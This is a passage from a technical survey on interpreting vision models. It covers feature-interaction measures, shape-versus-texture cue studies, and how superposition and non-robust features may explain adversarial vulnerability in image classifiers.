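That stops being true with three features. Suppose a unit outputs 1 only if an edge is red, vertical and thick. Shapley-Taylor gives each of the three pairs 1/3 and each single feature 0. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature 1/3, for a total of 2.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for exaggerating interactions like this and for sometimes giving them a sign that looks wrong. But Shapley-Taylor would give exactly the same numbers for a unit that gains 1/3 for every pair of features present, even though two features are enough to activate that unit.

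### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, use derivatives instead of removing features. An integrated-gradients attribution is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to it a second time. This measures how much feature *j* contributed to the attribution of feature *i*. For two different features, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

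There is also a term Γᵢᵢ for what each feature contributes by itself, and all the terms together sum to f(x) − f(x′).

The second derivative measures how the slope for one feature changes as the other feature changes. In a ReLU network this is zero almost everywhere, because the network is made of linear pieces. All the interactions are at the kinks between the pieces, where the derivative doesn't exist. Applied directly, the method would find no interaction in any ReLU network. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation,

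$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\log\big(1+e^{kz}\big)$$

which gets closer to a ReLU as *k* grows. The network needs no retraining.

In an example with an exclusive-or network, integrated gradients gave the same attributions whether both inputs were off or both were on. Integrated Hessians gave a negative interaction only when both inputs were on.

For the artificial units, the measured interactions have the right signs but not the sizes found in the two-by-two experiment. On a red vertical edge with a grey horizontal baseline, the interaction approaches +0.17 for C and −0.17 for R as *k* grows. The sum includes the interaction twice, as Γ for redness and verticality and again in the reverse order, and together these terms account for 0.35 of C's output of 1. The remaining 0.65 is attributed to the separate contributions of the two features, although neither can activate C without the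 other.

D is more troublesome. The straight path from baseline to image keeps *r* equal to *v*, so it runs along the kink. The interaction is then −k/16, or −0.6 for k = 10 and −6.3 for k = 100, so it mostly measures the smoothing. With r = 0.5 and v = 1, the interaction shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so it again fails to show the suppression.

### Cost, and results on transformers and CLIP

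Measuring the interaction between one pair of features in one context takes four evaluations of the model. Computing Shapley-type indices exactly requires the output for every subset of the features, which is 2ⁿ evaluations for n features. The vision transformer tested in *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) divides an image into 144 patches, which would take about 2 × 10⁴³ evaluations. *KernelSHAP-IQ* therefore groups the patches into 16 blocks, each 96 pixels wide, which reduces the number to 65,536. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) uses 9 or 16 blocks on the same model. Both papers use the exact values to check faster methods that sample the subsets.

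Sampling is also slow. Janizek and colleagues estimated that computing the Shapley interaction index for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each would take 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples. Integrated Hessians scale better because graphics processors can compute the derivatives in parallel.

The players in these tests are regions of the image, so the indices can't measure how the colour and orientation of one edge interact. Measuring that still requires altered images, such as the gratings.

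Interactions between regions are more useful for CLIP, whose output compares an image with a caption. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the four-cell formula, with the image and the caption as the two features. A black image represents the absence of the image, and a row of padding tokens represents the absence of the caption. CLIP's score is the dot product of an image vector and a text vector, which separate encoders compute from their own inputs. The mixed second derivative is therefore a product of two first derivatives, so this method avoids the ReLU problem without smoothing. It divides the interaction among all pairs of image patches and words, but it can't show how two patches of the same image interact.

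*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) includes those pairs too. One version of CLIP has 196 patches and up to 30 text tokens, which makes up to 25,425 pairs. The paper's method, FIxLIP, masks random sets of patches and words and fits a model with one term for each patch or word and one for each pair. Unlike Shapley indices, Banzhaf indices weight the sets as if each patch or word were kept with a fixed probability *p*. A higher *p* keeps more of the input, which avoids masked images unlike any in the training data. Because images and captions go through separate encoders, FIxLIP can combine every masked image with every masked caption. This made it practical to use 2²¹ combinations, about two million, for one image and caption.

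To test it, Baniecki and colleagues put four photographs in a grid and wrote captions naming one to four of the objects. The score is the share of the explanation with the right sign, which is positive between a word and its own photograph and negative between a word and the other photographs. Grad-ECLIP is a gradient-based map for CLIP, and XCLIP is the method of Moeller and colleagues.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
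|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Random explanations score 0.25. The low scores in the first two rows with four objects are expected because a map with one number per patch can't connect different words to different photographs. The test assumes that CLIP makes the right connections, so a low score could come from the model rather than the explanation. CLIP clearly didn't make the right connection in one example, where the strongest interaction for a caption about a doll was between the word "doll" and an image patch containing the written word "dollar".

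### Images that set two cues against each other

Another way to study two features is to show a model images in which they indicate different classes and see which class it chooses. The best-known experiment of this kind is by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, all from 16 categories such as cat, clock and elephant. They used only pictures that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. They then used a style-transfer algorithm to make 1,280 images that combined the shape from one picture with the texture from another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

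People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, which makes texture useless for classification. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%, so the preference isn't fixed by the architecture.

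This experiment shows whether the model's "cat" or "elephant" score is higher, but it doesn't measure an interaction. The image has a cat's shape without its texture, and an elephant's texture without its shape. To find out whether cat shape and cat texture strengthen each other, we would need the "cat" score for images with both features, each feature alone, and neither.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

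*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to how the conflict images were made. The textures also carry colours and pieces of outline, and they cover the background as well as the object, so the network gets more texture than shape. It also objects that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have pushed them towards shape.

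Their own experiment removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They cut images into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global or local shape, smoothed the surfaces to remove texture, or converted the image to greyscale. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs. The table gives accuracy as a fraction of accuracy on the original photographs.

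| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Disrupting local shape hurt the standard ResNet-50 far more than smoothing texture did. Modern training removed much of this weakness, and CLIP came close to matching people. The pattern also depends on the subject matter. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

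Comparing the columns is risky, though, because the treatments differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, smoothing preserved about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid preserved less than a fifth of the shape. This difference in strength may explain some of the difference between the two columns.

Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. The control was a set of unshuffled photographs with only the grid lines drawn on them. With a 4 × 4 grid, the standard ResNet-50 fell to 0.81 with the lines alone and to 0.55 with shuffling, so shuffling does more than add lines. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, the figures were 0.87 and 0.84, so the lines could explain most of that loss.

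Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only colour remained. Together with the single removals, these results form a two-by-two design for each pair of cues and could be used to calculate the interaction, but the researchers used them only to confirm the ranking of the cues.

### Why the two tests can disagree

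A network can classify conflict images by texture and still classify ordinary images correctly without it. Suppose each class score is 0.4 times the evidence from shape plus 0.6 times the evidence from texture. In every conflict image, the texture's class scores 0.6 and the shape's class scores 0.4, so the network looks completely biased towards texture. But if we remove the texture from an ordinary photograph, the correct class still scores 0.4 and the others score 0, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing the shape doesn't change it either. The conflict test shows which cue has the larger weight, while suppression shows whether the remaining cues are enough to classify the image correctly.

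The tests can even give opposite results. A network might classify by texture whenever an image has a distinctive one, but need shape for the many classes that have no distinctive texture. It would then lose more accuracy without shape than without texture, yet still classify by texture in most conflicts. A network that favours texture may also have learned about shape. In *Human Processes in Artificial Vision* (Harris, 2022), images optimised to maximise a class score contained the characteristic shapes of their classes as well as the colours.

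### Later replies

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both experiments. Among other things, they object to using a ratio, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape preference as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also checked whether people could recognise the cues in the conflict images. People's answers agreed at 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

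Their replacement dataset shows shape and texture in separate images. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes, half with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and half with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. For each image, they find the rank *r* of the correct class among all the model's classes. They then average 1/*r* to get one sensitivity for shape and another for texture. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images.

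Reporting two sensitivities is an improvement. As Kim, Lee and colleagues stored networks' numbers with fewer bits, accuracy fell while the conflict test showed a growing preference for shape. The separate scores showed that the networks were getting worse at using both cues. But the 0.49 depends on which classes they chose, and their test can't measure an interaction because no image contains both cues. Their complaint that Burgert and colleagues also rely on a ratio seems weak, because that ratio compares results with a cue removed to results on the original photographs, not to results for the other cue.

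Global shape is itself an interaction between parts of the image. If a network only added up evidence from separate patches, rearranging them would affect its output only through the new edges this creates. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests for interactions between patches in vision transformers by restricting their attention. DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, did much worse on a test of how parts are arranged when it could attend only to patches one or two steps away. Blocking attention to only those nearby patches had little effect.

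### What counts as absent, and on which scale?

All these measurements compare a feature with its absence, so they require a choice about how to represent absence. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) notes that painting over part of an image can add a new feature as well as remove an old one, so the choice of filler changes both Shapley values and interactions. In vision transformers, a cleaner option is to block attention to the missing patches.

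Another option is to fill the gap with values from the training data, but this can create an interaction that the model doesn't have. Suppose a unit outputs *r* and ignores verticality, and half of the training edges are red and vertical while the other half are grey and horizontal. If we hide the colour of a vertical edge and fill it in from the vertical edges in the training data, we get red. The average output is then 1 with both features known, 1 with either one known, and 0.5 with neither, so I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Filling in colours from all training edges, regardless of orientation, gives 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which is correct. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes the same distinction for the Shapley-Taylor index. The index satisfies an axiom about ignored features when the filled-in values don't depend on the features still present,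 but not when they do.

The output scale matters just as much. Suppose each of two features adds 2 to a logit, so their interaction in the logit is 0. In a model with two classes, if the logit starts at −4, the probabilities are 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with either one, and 0.50 with both, so the interaction in the probability is +0.28. If the logit starts at 0, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the interaction is −0.28. The same two features seem to cooperate on the first image and to be redundant on the second, where the probability is already 0.50 without them. *KernelSHAP-IQ* and *SVARM-IQ* measure the probability of the predicted class, so some of the interactions they find between patches may come from the softmax. *MultiSHAP* uses the logit when the model answers questions about images.

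Some interactions don't depend on the choice of output scale. If one feature raises the output when a second is absent and lowers it when the second is present, as in exclusive-or, it will do so on any scale that keeps the outputs in the same order.

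## Why do overlapping features make a model vulnerable to small perturbations?

An adversarial perturbation can fool a model by changing thousands of pixel values slightly, often by less than 1% of their range, whereas the experiments in the previous section make large changes to one or two features. One explanation is that overlapping features inside the model let many small changes add up.

### Projected gradient descent

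Researchers usually find these perturbations with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The attacker chooses a budget ε, the largest change allowed, and then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability, so the gradient shows how to change each pixel to make the model more wrong.
2. Move the image a small distance α in that direction.
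3. If the total change now exceeds the budget, replace the image with the nearest one that stays within it. This is the projection.

In the most common version, the budget applies to each pixel value separately. With L for the loss, y for the correct class and Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

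and the projection clips every change to the range from −ε to ε. Another version limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This is the L2 budget. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class lowers the loss for that class instead of raising it for the correct one.

### How small changes add up

Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and vulnerability to small perturbations. In their toy networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

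The readout formula from the first section suggests why overlap makes a model vulnerable. On ordinary images, the sum of its interference terms is usually small enough for a negative bias to remove. But Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can choose a perturbation that gives all the terms the same sign.

Suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target feature, and an attacker can change the features directly with an L2 budget of e. Using the whole budget on the target raises its reading by e. Raising each of the other 100 features by e/10 uses the same budget and raises the target's reading by 100 × 0.1 × e/10 = e. The attacker can therefore raise the reading just as much without changing the target feature itself. Splitting the budget between the target and the other features can raise the reading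 by 1.41e.

### Four features in two dimensions

Take four features with strengths x₁ to x₄, each of which is the evidence for one class. A layer with two dimensions stores them at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so features 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, and so do features 2 and 4. The model computes each class score by projecting onto the direction of that class's feature:

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_3,\quad z_2 = x_2 - x_4,\quad z_3 = x_3 - x_1,\quad z_4 = x_4 - x_2$$

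To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker has to raise the margin between them:

$$z_2 - z_1 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_4$$

The best change is therefore proportional to (−1, 1, 1, −1). It raises feature 3 and lowers feature 4, although the attack does not involve classes 3 and 4. With an L2 budget of e, each input changes by e/2 and the margin rises by 4 × e/2 = 2e. In a layer with four dimensions and no overlap, the margin would be x₂ − x₁. The attacker would change only those two inputs, by e/√2 each, and the margin would rise by 1.41e.

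The overlap also lets the attacker change the prediction without changing the right answer. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the margin is −1 and a budget just over 0.5 is enough to reverse it. The inputs are then about (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25). Feature 1 is still by far the strongest, but the model predicts class 2. Without overlap, the prediction changes only when x₂ exceeds x₁, and then class 2 is correct. (If strengths can't fall below zero, the attacker has to leave feature 4 alone, and the margin rises by 1.73e.)

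Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, prove the general rule for a linear network. Let **W**ₑ be the matrix that maps the inputs into the layer, and let **w**ⱼ and **w**ₖ be the directions along which the network reads classes *j* and *k*. A perturbation **δ** changes the margin of class *k* over class *j* by the dot product of **δ** with **W**ₑᵀ(**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ). A dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the best perturbation for a given L2 budget is

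$$\boldsymbol{\delta} \;\propto\; \mathbf{W}_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j)$$

Each input changes in proportion to how well its own direction lines up with **w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ.

A model's vulnerability depends on how its features are arranged as well as how many there are. Stevinson and colleagues compare two layers that each store three features in two dimensions, with features 1 and 2 at a right angle. If feature 3 lies halfway between them, it overlaps equally with both and plays no part in an attack from class 1 to class 2, so the margin rises by 1.41e, as it would with no overlap. If feature 3 lies at −45 degrees, next to feature 1 and away from feature 2, the attacker also lowers feature 3, and the margin rises by 2e.

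The halfway arrangement is still vulnerable. When only feature 1 is active at the start, an attack towards class 3 succeeds with a perturbation budget of about 0.36, compared with 0.71 without overlap, and it works mostly by raising feature 2.

### Tests in small networks

Stevinson and colleagues tested the rule on an artificial task. Each input is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the right answer after each attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. The networks had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

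The perturbations that PGD found were close to the predicted ones. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. This agreement is almost automatic, because the formula for the best perturbation is the gradient of the margin and PGD also follows a gradient. The similarity is below 1 largely because the loss PGD uses also depends on the other classes.

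Attacks without access to the gradient are a better test. With 90 classes and a smaller budget, PGD had a similarity of 0.97. SPSA, which estimates the gradient by trying small changes, had 0.79, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, had 0.55.

When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, and so didn't need to compress them, the network stored the classes at right angles, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. As the four-feature example shows, a network without overlap ranks the classes by their true evidence, so its prediction changes only when the right answer does. This depends on the correct rule for the task being a simple sum, and there is no such rule for photographs.

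They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes make the task harder even without overlap, so comparing results along a row is slightly misleading. Comparing similar numbers of classes is fairer. Accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. So compression makes a large difference here, though the wider layer might also help in other ways.

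#### Why attacks transfer

An attack made for one network often works on another, which is puzzling if attacks exploit accidents of training. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data and tested attacks from one network on the others. The share of attacks that transferred was 5% when the inputs were independent, 33% when the inputs for pairs of classes tended to occur together, and 98% when the correlations linked all the classes in a ring.

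The correlations seem to work by fixing the arrangement of the features. Networks trained on independent inputs can place the features around a circle in any order, so an attack whose effects add up in one network may cancel out in another. The ring of correlations fixes this order up to a rotation, which preserves all the overlaps and therefore the best attack.

### Tests in vision transformers

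To test real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful attack from a source class *s* to a target class *t*, they compared each class vector's overlap with **w**ₜ − **w**ₛ to the perturbation's effect on that class's score, estimated from the gradients. They left out the source and target classes because the two measures would agree for those classes in any successful attack.

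In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation between the two lists fell as the bottleneck widened:

| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
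| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Geometry explains part of this fall. All ten class scores come from the bottleneck, so with two dimensions the perturbation can only move them in a few ways. If the class vectors were evenly spread around a circle, a random shift that favoured the target over the source would give an average correlation of about 0.64 over all ten classes. The measured 0.89 is higher, but it should be compared with 0.64 rather than zero.

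The last column matters more for vulnerability. The attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 2/255, left all four models with 11% to 14% accuracy, although accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with width from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The attack results are also evidence against overlapping class vectors as the main cause. With ten dimensions, the class vectors barely overlap, yet the attack still cuts accuracy from 89% to 14%. Most of the weakness in these transformers must come from somewhere else, perhaps from overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't measure.

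Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and in some models that weakness may not be superposition.

The features in these experiments are also class vectors, the weights used to detect "truck" or "car" from the last layer, rather than colours or orientations. The same algebra would apply to unit D if, as in the first section, the layer before it stored redness and verticality in opposite directions. An attacker with an L2 budget of e could then raise the reading r − v by 1.41e by increasing redness and making the edge less vertical, instead of by e through redness alone. Stevinson and colleagues did not test such a case.

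Features can also overlap because they are related. In the transformers trained on CIFAR-10, "cat" lay relatively close to "dog", and networks from different random starts developed similar patterns. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from structural interference, where the overlap reflects a real relation between features. Removing structural interference might also remove information the model needs.

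### Does training against attacks reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they increased superposition by making the features rarer, the networks became more vulnerable. They then used *adversarial training*, which adds attacked examples, paired with the correct answers, to the training data. The resulting networks represented fewer features per dimension and had half as much interference between features, on average, as the ordinary networks.

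Making features rarer also changes the data used to test the attack. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this and argue that the change should work against their result. Their adversarial training experiment avoids the problem because it let them compare networks trained with equally rare features.

But the amount of superposition did not fully determine vulnerability. Vulnerability dropped when the features settled into opposite pairs, as in the four-feature example, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others. In their networks, the output ReLU may help, since it sets the negative reading of an opposite feature to zero.

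#### Reconstruction error in ResNets

Nobody knows the true features of a large network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, on ResNet18 classifiers. Salman and colleagues had trained these classifiers on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. With the same number of directions per image, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

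Gorton and Lewis take lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition, and write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. Robust networks could also have lower error because they have fewer features active per image. For example, two layers could each store 100 features at right angles, and so have no superposition, but one could have 8 features active per image and the other 20. An autoencoder limited to 8 directions per image can reconstruct the first layer perfectly but not the second. The error therefore depends on how many features are active as well as on how much they overlap.

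Gorton and Lewis also describe the network inconsistently. They call it a ResNet18 but give the widths of its four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which match a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. Either the widths or the name must be wrong. This probably doesn't affect the comparison between robust and ordinary versions, but superposition is relative to width, so the absolute numbers are hard to interpret.

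In the last stage, the average number of active dictionary features rose by a factor of 2.8, from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD attack. In the earlier stages, it rose by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. We should expect this if attacks work by activating many overlapping features at once.

There are two reasons for caution. A single-step gradient attack barely changed the number of active features in the last stage (from 126 to 128), so if it fools the network, it does so without activating many more of them. Attacked images also produce unusual activations, and an autoencoder may need many directions to represent these simply because it was not trained on anything like them.

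### The rival account: predictive but brittle patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this vulnerability to the data. They argue that photographs contain patterns that really do predict the class but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Training a model only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns.

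They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label. It is *robust* if it still does after the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

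A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph is, on average, 0.01 above its overall mean for dogs and 0.01 below it for cats, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single number is almost useless for telling the animals apart. But the noise in the average of all 3,072 is only 0.1/√3072 = 0.0018, so a model can use that average to identify the animal almost every time. Lowering every number by 0.02 shifts a dog's average to the value expected for a cat, so the model would misclassify it. A single unit can compute this average, so a model can be vulnerable to small perturbations without any superposition.

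#### The relabelling experiment

To show that such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule based on the original class in another. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the target class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled throughout, with pictures of dogs labelled "ship" or "cat". Yet a new network trained on it classified normal, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

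They also made a dataset meant to contain only robust features. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until its last-layer activations in an adversarially trained network matched the photograph's. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network that was accurate and fairly robust on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's activations, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

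Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that non-robust features explain every attack. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't use these features. A new network can't learn to classify normal images from those examples.

Researchers disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as always noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with robust features, while others are artefacts of the dataset. For instance, if a network has entangled a faint texture with the shape of a snout, adding the texture could also activate the snout feature. Such an attack would fit both accounts.

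### Where the two accounts agree

The relabelling result seems to favour brittle patterns, but Gorton and Lewis argue that interference can explain it too, because the perturbations contain combinations of features that the network really uses. The four-feature example supports this. The best attacks on class 2 are proportional to:

| Original class | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
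| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

If we relabel all the attacked inputs as class 2, the changes to x₁ and x₃ cancel on average, but class 2 still goes with a higher x₂ and a lower x₄. A new network that learned this rule would do well on clean data. So relabelling with random targets can succeed even when interference causes the vulnerability.

Both accounts also explain why attacks transfer, meaning that an attack designed for one network can work on another. Ilyas and colleagues propose that networks trained on similar data learn the same brittle patterns, and Stevinson and colleagues propose that these networks arrange their features in the same way.

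A third paper, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), tries to connect the accounts. Elimadi suggests that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store and so reduces superposition. He used the same toy set-up as Gorton and Lewis, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity he tested. Ordinary networks kept all 100 at two of those levels.

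Elimadi's experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes can occur, but the sizes of the features nearly guaranteed this result. He set the attack budget to 10% of the average length of the input vector, which is about 1 by a rough calculation from his settings, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack can therefore erase or fake a weak feature completely, so a network that has to withstand it gains little by representing one.

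### What would separate them?

The accounts differ on whether an attack should change features that carry no information about either the original class or the target class. In the four-feature example, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 raises feature 3, even though feature 3 is not evidence for either class. An attack that only exploited patterns that predict the two classes would not change it. The change in the "ship" score during the attack from "truck" to "car" looks like the same effect, but ships may share visual patterns with cars, so it doesn't show which account is right. A clean test needs features that researchers know to be irrelevant to both classes.

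Another test is whether vulnerability goes up and down with superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, provide the best evidence against a simple version of the interference account. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each dictionary direction's share pᵢ of the total activation. The number of *effective features* is then

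$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If four directions have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer. In toy networks, where the true amount of superposition was known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise or lower F, whereas it should always lower F if superposition causes vulnerability. In small networks that distinguish two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Making that network narrower weakened the rise, which disappeared at a quarter of the normal width. The researchers conclude that networks with spare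 capacity gain features as a defense, while networks without it lose some.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis, who studied ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes make the task much harder, so a ResNet18 may have no spare capacity. The measures also differ. F depends on how evenly the network uses the dictionary, not on the angles between the directions, so a network could gain effective features while reducing the overlaps that an attacker can exploit. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only for comparisons, because it changes with the autoencoder's settings.

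These results make it hard to argue that more superposition always means more vulnerability. Vulnerability could still depend on how the features are arranged, and the toy networks support this explanation. Testing it in a large network would require changing the overlaps while keeping the data and training objective the same, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do in a real model. Bereska and colleagues suggest trying architectures that discourage superposition, such as networks with a different activation function, and measuring whether they become more robust.

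## What can adversarial perturbations show about a model's features?

A perturbation that changes a model's output is evidence of what the model responds to. But it usually looks like noise, so it's hard to tell which features it altered. Researchers make attacks easier to interpret by measuring known concepts inside the model during the attack, or by restricting the attack to changes that people can recognise.

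### What a successful attack establishes

If a perturbation changes the output, then that change is *sufficient* to alter the output on that image. The size of the smallest successful change is also informative. Suppose an attacker can change redness and verticality directly, starts from a red vertical edge, and wants to move each artificial unit's output by 0.5:

| Unit | Output | Smallest change in (r, v) | Length of the change |
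|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 |
| C | 1 to 0.5 | (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.35 |
| R | 1 to 0.5 | (−0.75, −0.75) | 1.06 |
| D | 0 to 0.5 | (0, −0.5) | 0.50 |

The lengths of the perturbations distinguish A, C and R, but integrated gradients from a grey horizontal baseline could not. The attack on D shows that verticality was suppressing the unit. A gradient-based attack could miss this, because D's gradient is zero wherever verticality exceeds redness.

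Real attackers change pixels, and they can use anything the model responds to. Suppose that unit A also responds to a faint texture of strength *n*, which never exceeds 0.01 in photographs:

$$A' = \frac{r+v}{2} + 5n$$

In photographs, the texture *n* adds at most 0.05 to the output, while redness and verticality together can add 1. But on a grey horizontal edge, the smallest change that raises A′ by 0.5 increases *n* by 0.098 and redness and verticality by only 0.0098 each. Someone who inferred from this attack what normally drives the unit would pick the texture and almost miss colour and orientation. So an attack doesn't show that its direction matters on natural images. To test that, we would have to measure how much natural images vary along the direction and how the output changes when we remove that variation.

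### Following concepts through an attack

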